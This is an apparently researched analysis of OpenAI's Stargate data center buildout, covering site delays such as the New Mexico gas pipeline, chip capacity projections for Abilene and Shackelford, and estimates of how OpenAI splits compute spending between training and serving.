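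OpenAI may be having doubts too. After candidates who favor data center restrictions did well in the November 2026 midterm elections, Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that the company was discussing whether to revise its 2027 capacity expectations. The same day, Friar told CNBC that the expansion would go ahead. Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) adds that OpenAI will stop using non-disclosure agreements when it discusses new sites with public officials. The two reports are compatible, since OpenAI could keep building but expect to finish later. OpenAI has perhaps a two in three chance of ending 2027 with less than 12 GW.

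Not every contract commits OpenAI to the full amount. Friar wrote in January that capital is committed "in tranches against real demand" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025*, 2026). Besides giving up the Abilene expansion, OpenAI has paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped a site in Norway, according to The Decoder. Its spending plans have still kept rising, to about $856 billion for computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030 (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

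### The other American Stargate sites

Abilene was the only one of the seven American Stargate sites in Epoch AI's April 2026 survey with any working chips. The seven sites total just over 9 GW of facility power, and Epoch AI projected that the five other large sites would be complete in the last quarter of 2028. The survey does not include the Ohio lease, which came four months later.

In Milam County, Texas, SB Energy is building a 1.2 GW campus and plans to supply most of its power from new generation and storage. Regulatory filings showed the first building ready for delivery by October 2026, but OpenAI's experience at Abilene suggests that filling it with chips could take months more. SB Energy is also building the much larger Ohio campus and has put off its stock market listing, so paying for both may be harder.

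Vantage, a data center developer, is building a 1.3 GW campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where solar, wind and batteries are to supply 70% of the power. Related Digital is building a 1.4 GW campus in Saline Township, Michigan, where the local utility, DTE Energy, will supply the power. Residents have opposed the Michigan project. Both sites were at the foundation stage in early 2026, when Abilene's third and fourth buildings were nearly finished.

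The site in Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a factory where SoftBank and the electronics maker Foxconn will produce servers and other data center equipment. Epoch AI expects a data center of no more than 0.3 GW there, and the town has banned more data centers. OpenAI had said that the Lordstown and Milam County sites could together reach 1.5 GW by 2027, but that now looks unachievable.

### Gas for the New Mexico site

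Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, has the worst delay of the seven sites and would also be the largest. It is to have 1,750 MW of IT power and 5.1 million H100e by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. That is five times Abilene's computing power. In June 2026, satellite images showed structural work on the main buildings but no finished roofs.

The campus will make its own electricity. Oracle has replaced the original gas turbines and diesel generators with Bloom Energy fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it (Oracle, 2026). The fuel cells cut local pollution and use very little water, but they need a large, steady supply of natural gas. The 17-mile pipeline that would bring it crosses state-owned land.

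New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, rejected the pipeline's route in March and again in July. In August, the pipeline company delayed its start date from August 15, 2026, to February 1, 2027, as The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) reports. Oracle told reporters that the project "remains on schedule", according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026).

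The February date looks unrealistic. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by SemiAnalysis, explains that the pipeline company first tried a fast federal procedure that works only if nobody objects. Objections ended that attempt in May. A full review takes 18 to 24 months, so if it started then, it would finish between November 2027 and May 2028. The company also looked into an exemption for pipelines within a single state, but conceded that it didn't qualify. An alternative route failed because a landowner refused permission.

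Trucks could bring in enough liquefied gas for at most 100 to 200 MW. Every 100 MW would need about 55 tankers a day, so the full 2.45 GW of fuel cells would need more than 1,300 a day. As of mid-July, the fuel cells did not have their air permit either.

SemiAnalysis later concluded that the site would slip to 2029. Oracle appears to share some of the concern in private. The Financial Times reported in October that Oracle had warned its partners in September of a possible delay to the power supply, but had kept its planned opening date. If regulators approve the pipeline by the spring of 2028 and construction is quick, gas could still arrive before the end of that year. But OpenAI would then be unable to start using the site building by building, as it did at Abilene a year before that campus was complete. The first large training run in New Mexico is unlikely before 2029.

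### Shackelford County and the effect of newer chips

The next important site for OpenAI's training runs is probably in Shackelford County, 20 km from Abilene. Vantage is building ten data centers there, and Oracle will own the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 1,400 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 3,623,000 H100s, at a capital cost of $53 billion. The campus won't have to wait for a grid connection, because Vantage has ordered more than 670 gas engines that can generate 2.58 GW, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

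Shackelford would have 1.7 times Abilene's IT power but about 3.6 times its computing power, because its chips would provide more computing power per megawatt. Abilene's Blackwell chips provide about 1,240 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI expects Shackelford to use two versions of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. It projects about 2,200 H100e per megawatt in the first five buildings and nearly 3,000 in the last five, which open from April 2028. The average is about 2,590, or 2.1 times Abilene's.

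Part of this gain comes from newer chips, and OpenAI would get most of that part only if it could do nearly all of the training in 8-bit or lower precision. The H100e measures only 8-bit speed, which improves much more than 16-bit speed from Blackwell to Rubin. If Nesov's ratio of 4.4 between the two speeds holds for all of Shackelford's Rubin chips, the campus would have only about 1.6 times Abilene's computing power in 16-bit, roughly in line with its extra electricity. A 100-day run on the whole campus at 35% utilisation would then be about 5e27 FLOP in 16-bit, compared with 2.2e28 in 8-bit.

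The projection is also sensitive to assumptions about chips that few customers have used yet. In April 2026, Epoch AI used the general trend in energy efficiency to project 4.2 million H100e at Shackelford. By July it had lowered the figure by 14%, with no change in the IT power.

Epoch AI estimates when each Shackelford building will be running by taking the construction deadline in Texas filings and adding six months for installing and testing the equipment. This method should avoid the mistake it made with Abilene's third and fourth buildings. The first building would be running in August 2027, and three buildings with 925,000 H100e by mid-November 2027. Shackelford would pass Abilene's computing power with the fourth building in February 2028, and all ten would be running by November 2028. Vantage has said it will hand over its first building in late 2026, but Oracle would only be able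 to start moving in then.

Shackelford alone therefore could not support a larger run than Abilene before 2028. A 100-day run that started when the fourth building opened would end in late May 2028, and one on the full campus could not end before February 2029.

OpenAI could benefit sooner by using the two campuses together. In November 2027 they would have a total of about 1.9 million H100e, nearly twice what Abilene has now. They are 20 km apart, so the delay between them would be negligible. OpenAI would still need a high-capacity link and a way to divide the work between Blackwell and Rubin chips, but neither problem looks as hard as making all eight Abilene buildings work together.

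In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that if training runs kept growing on trend, the largest one in late 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100e. Together, the two Texas campuses would reach that in March 2028, and Shackelford alone would reach it in October 2028. If OpenAI relied on these sites, it would fall between a few months and a year behind the trend. It could catch up by using a large Microsoft site, such as the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, if Microsoft let it use enough of the chips there.

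## How OpenAI divides its compute between training and serving

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024 and $16 billion in 2025, and planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. It does not publish how it divides the money between serving its users and R&D, which covers experiments, unreleased models and final training runs. Press reports and leaked documents allow rough estimates.

| Year | R&D compute | Serving | Serving's share | Basis |
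|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Press reports of investor documents |
| 2025 | $7.9 billion | $8.4 billion | 52% | Press reports; other evidence gives 36% to 71% |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $14.1 billion | 31% | OpenAI's own forecasts |

### Final training runs took about a tenth of R&D compute in 2024

The Information and The New York Times reported the 2024 figures from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years". Amortizing means spreading a cost over several years' accounts, so OpenAI's actual research spending that year was higher than $1 billion. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, which gives $2 billion. It then added this to the training figure to get $5 billion of R&D compute, because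 nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training.

The two-year schedule is a guess, but it has little effect on the split. With a three-year schedule, R&D compute would be $6 billion and serving's share would fall from 26% to 23%. The documents also included projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI checked the serving cost against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and got a margin of around 50%, which is plausible.

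To find how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, Epoch AI looked at the models OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. This window falls later than the spending period because models usually come out some months after their training.

The largest of these models was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its training cost by multiplying an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives about $390 million. Using the low end of all three ranges gives $130 million, and using the high end gives $1.2 billion.

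For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP first and converted them to money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

Training GPT-4o took an estimated 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP. A training run of 2.2e25 FLOP on H100s, in 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation, would need about 18 million chip-hours, or $35 million at $2 an hour. That is less than a tenth of the GPT-4.5 figure. Epoch AI assumed that that year's reasoning models, such as o1, needed 1% to 30% as much compute as the models they were built on.

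The final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that. Even at the top of the estimated range, final runs would have taken only a little over a quarter of the R&D total, so it seems safe to conclude that most of the money went elsewhere.

For comparison, the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million, each over about a year. Both companies also publish most of their models, which makes spending on their final training runs easier to estimate. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that these runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

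MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share would be about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

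These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably did a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's experiments reached half the utilisation of its final runs, final runs with 10% of the spending did about 18% of the FLOP.

### An even split in 2025, with conflicting evidence

OpenAI's reported cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Sacra puts the 2025 cost of serving at $8.4 billion, which leaves $7.9 billion for R&D. Epoch AI also describes that year's split as roughly even.

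On these figures, OpenAI's serving costs more than quadrupled in a year while its R&D compute grew by about 60%. Demand was the main reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that more people used ChatGPT and its API than OpenAI had expected, so the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice.

OpenAI's audited accounts point to a larger share for R&D. In June 2026 the blogger Ed Zitron published figures from the accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion for "cost of revenue", the direct cost of delivering its products. If all of that was for compute, 36% went to serving. TechSpot also read the cost of revenue as mostly serving and the R&D payments as mostly training.

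The accounts don't fit the press reports exactly. The two payments to Microsoft add up to $16.6 billion, more than the $16.3 billion that is supposed to cover every cloud company. Some of the money may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which is not a payment for computing. OpenAI's total cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, less than the $8.4 billion reported for serving alone. OpenAI may count part of the cost of serving free users as marketing, which included $527 million paid to Microsoft, but that would explain only part of the difference. After the leak, Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* that it was hard to know what to think of the numbers.

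An earlier leak suggests instead that OpenAI spent more on serving than on R&D in both 2024 and 2025. In November 2025, Zitron published what he described as OpenAI's spending on serving through Azure, Microsoft's cloud: about $3.8 billion in 2024 and $8.7 billion in the first nine months of 2025. If the last quarter only matched the average of the first three, the 2025 total was $11.6 billion, or 71% of the reported cloud spending. The leaked figure for 2024 is twice the one in the investor documents and would raise serving's share that year from 26% to 55%.

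The leaked Azure figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audited accounts. The leaked serving cost for nine months is higher than the audited cost of revenue for all of 2025. Both could be accurate if Azure counts every job that generates text as serving, including jobs that OpenAI's researchers ran, which OpenAI's accountants would put under R&D. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have confirmed the leak.

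| Evidence for 2025 | Serving's share |
|---|---|
| Payments to Microsoft in the audited accounts | 36% |
| Epoch AI's assumption in a study of GPT-5's profitability | 40% |
| Reported serving cost as a share of reported cloud spending | 52% |
| Azure leak, extended to the full year | 71% |

Serving probably took between 35% and 55% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. The audited accounts deserve the most weight, though they cover only one supplier. Anthropic's split was similar, with $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* leaves OpenAI out of the comparison because reports on its finances are less clear-cut.

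All these estimates, except perhaps the Azure leak, leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. If counting those chips added 25% to OpenAI's compute, an even split between serving and R&D would become 60% serving and 40% R&D. There is less reason to count them now, because OpenAI stopped receiving a share of that revenue in April 2026 and cannot move those chips to research.

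### The plan for 2026 favored R&D again

Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Forecasts from early in the year were $32 billion for training, according to The Decoder, and $14.1 billion for serving, according to Sacra. These total about $46 billion, close to Brockman's figure, with training making up 69%. The training forecast probably includes research, since no other item is large enough to include it.

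OpenAI has not disclosed the actual split for 2026, but its revenue suggests that serving has cost more than planned. OpenAI had expected revenue of $30 billion for the year. It took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue rose by around 50% in the third. In October, OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion. If revenue stayed at that rate through the fourth quarter, the year's total would be near $35 billion. If serving costs grew in line with revenue, they would reach about $16 billion, or a third of the planned compute spending.

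The total seems to be on course. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year, which would bring it to about $49 billion in 2026.

In early 2026, OpenAI forecast similar proportions through 2030. It expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models over that period, including nearly $440 billion, or two thirds, on training. It has since raised its spending plans, so the proportions may have changed.

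Final training runs may now take an even smaller share of R&D than in 2024. The best guess for GPT-6 Astra's pretraining is 100,000 GPUs for 60 days, or 144 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $580 million, less than 2% of the $32 billion. For final runs to reach 10%, OpenAI would have had to run them on 100,000 GPUs for eleven months of the year. That is possible, because it released several models in 2026 and their reinforcement learning also counts, but a share of 3% to 8% seems more likely.

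### Why a developer might spend similar amounts on both

In early 2024 Sam Altman said that OpenAI's models generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A large model at the time was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one. A year of serving therefore took OpenAI roughly as much compute as one training run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that this similarity was not a coincidence.

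The argument relies on a trade-off between training compute and serving compute. A developer can train a small model on more text until it performs as well as a larger one, which reduces the compute needed to serve each token. Or the developer can use less compute for training and have a weaker model generate several answers and pick the best, which takes more compute for every user. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI assumes that ten times as much training compute cuts the compute needed for serving to about a tenth, at the same quality.

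Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving, for a total of 101. With ten times the training compute and a tenth of the serving compute, it would use 10 units for each and give users the same quality for a total of 20. Another tenfold step would take 100 units for training and 1 for serving, which brings the total back to 101, so the equal split uses the least compute.

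The best split changes if the exchange rate does. If 1% more training saved 2% of serving, a developer should keep adding training until that budget was twice the serving budget. At that point, 1% of one equals 2% of the other, and shifting more money gains nothing. From a budget of 300 units, 200 would go to training and 100 to serving. In general:

training spending ÷ serving spending = percentage of serving saved per 1% of extra training

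A developer should therefore spend ten times as much on training as on serving, or the reverse, only if the exchange rate is also about ten to one. The known techniques have less lopsided rates. For training a smaller model on more text, Epoch AI cites a limit of about 16 times more training in exchange for 5 times less serving. At the average rate over that range, the formula would give training 37% of the budget. Generating many answers and checking them with little compute can replace up to a thousandfold increase in training but requires a millionfold increase in serving, which would give training 67%. OpenAI's estimated R&D share was 74% in 2024, not far above this range, and 48% in 2025, within it.

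That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the argument is about training the model being served, and most of OpenAI's R&D compute goes to experiments. In 2024, OpenAI spent almost four times as much on serving as on final training runs. Experiments can also find methods that make serving cheaper, but the formula doesn't describe by how much.

The trade-off also has limits, because a small model eventually stops improving with more text. If the number of users keeps growing after that, the compute needed to serve them can grow too, and more training can't reduce it. Developers also have to choose a model's size before they know how many people will use it, and OpenAI misjudged demand badly in 2025.

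Growth also complicates the comparison, because a company that expects far more users next year should train for that larger number. Its training budget will then look too big for this year's serving. OpenAI forecast revenue of about $62 billion for 2027 and future margins of at least 52%, which implies up to about $30 billion of serving costs that year. That is close to the $32 billion it planned to spend on training in 2026. So a single-year split of more than two to one in favor of R&D can still be consistent with Epoch AI's argument.

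### Why the boundary blurs

Reinforcement learning makes it hard to say what counts as training, because most of the chips used for it generate text, as they would in serving. If reinforcement learning took half of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2026, and OpenAI used the same share of those chips to generate text as Microsoft AI did, about 60% of all OpenAI's compute would go to generating text, even though serving accounts for only 31% of compute spending.

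OpenAI's researchers also use its models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that their use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. An agent writing code for an experiment runs on the same software as one working for a customer, but its cost counts as R&D spending.

A company can also switch chips between serving and training within a day. It needs enough chips to serve its users at the busiest hour, so many are underused at night. If demand fell by half for eight hours, a group of 100,000 GPUs would have 50,000 to spare, or 400,000 GPU-hours a night. Those GPUs could load another model within minutes and generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Pretraining could not easily use them because it needs the same chips for weeks.

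Peter Hoeschele, who ran OpenAI's Stargate data center team, made a similar point at an event around late 2025. Clay Magouyrk of Oracle asked him how OpenAI divides its computing between training models and running them. "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," he answered, according to The Information. He said that the models should ideally run all the time, constantly sampling (generating text), training and improving. The Information took him to mean that models now use more computing while answering a question. But he mentioned sampling and training together, which fits reinforcement learning at least as well.

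Hoeschele was describing an ideal, and OpenAI still separates training from serving when it buys hardware. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced a deal with Nvidia for "next generation inference compute", and the Cerebras chips OpenAI ordered a month earlier are mainly useful for serving. OpenAI also has to separate the two in its accounts, because investors want to know what it costs to serve a customer.

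### Two ways OpenAI could divide the Abilene campus

OpenAI uses Abilene for both training and serving, as Tom's Hardware reported in March 2026, but it has never said how much of the campus it uses for each. The table compares two possibilities for the finished campus of about 400,000 GPUs. In one, OpenAI divides Abilene the way it planned to divide its whole 2026 budget. In the other, it reserves 90% of the campus for R&D.

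| | Same split as the whole company | Mostly R&D |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs for R&D | 276,000 | 360,000 |
| GPUs for serving | 124,000 | 40,000 |
| 100-day pretraining run on all the R&D GPUs | 1.8e27 FLOP | 2.3e27 FLOP |
| Tokens served per second | 15 million | 5 million |

The training figures assume 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. The serving figures assume a model with a trillion active parameters, running at 5% of the chips' peak 8-bit throughput.

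Serving capacity differs threefold between the two cases, but the largest possible run differs by only 30%. The size of OpenAI's next run depends more on how many R&D chips it diverts from experiments and reinforcement learning. If final runs got 10% of R&D chip time, OpenAI could use 100,000 GPUs for about 100 days a year in the first case, enough for one run somewhat longer than Astra's probably was, and for about 130 days in the second.

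The company-wide split is weak evidence of which case is closer to the truth, because Abilene has only about a sixth of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI could reserve 90% of the campus for R&D and keep its overall split by giving R&D 65% of the chips at its other sites instead of 69%, a change nobody outside the company would notice.

Abilene's network is a reason for OpenAI to favor R&D there, because the company has few other places where it can connect so many chips for one job, while it can serve users from almost any site. Its past use of the campus also suggests a preference for R&D. If Astra's pretraining was under way by the end of May 2026, that run was using around 60% of the campus's roughly 169,000 GPUs at the time. The argument is weaker now that the campus has more than twice as many chips and OpenAI has many more paying customers. There is perhaps a 70% chance that R&D gets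 a larger share of Abilene's compute than of OpenAI's compute as a whole.

The clearest evidence would be a confirmed training job on more than 276,000 of the campus's GPUs, because in the first case OpenAI could run one only by taking chips from serving. But the job would show only how OpenAI used the campus while it ran, and OpenAI could return the chips to serving customers afterwards.

Electricity use could also help show the split between training and serving. User demand rises and falls over the day, while a pretraining run draws power steadily for weeks, apart from sudden drops when it stops. If the campus's power use followed the American working day, a large part of the campus would probably be serving users. Steady use would be weaker evidence of pretraining, because OpenAI could be running reinforcement learning when user demand is low. The grid operator and Crusoe can presumably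 see how power use at Abilene varies, but they don't publish it.

Internet traffic would reveal very little, because text is compact. Fifteen million tokens a second is roughly half a gigabit per second, about what one fast home connection carries.

OpenAI's financial filings may be the most likely source for how Abilene's compute is split between training and serving. OpenAI is preparing to go public, and Denain and Wu say the listing could provide better data on compute spending. Abilene was the only one of Oracle's Stargate sites for OpenAI with working chips in 2026, so most of what OpenAI paid Oracle that year was probably for Abilene. If a filing divided those payments between R&D and cost of revenue, as the leaked accounts did for payments to Microsoft, it would give a good estimate of the campus's split. But the leaked accounts probably list payments to Microsoft separately because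 Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI may not have to do the same for Oracle.
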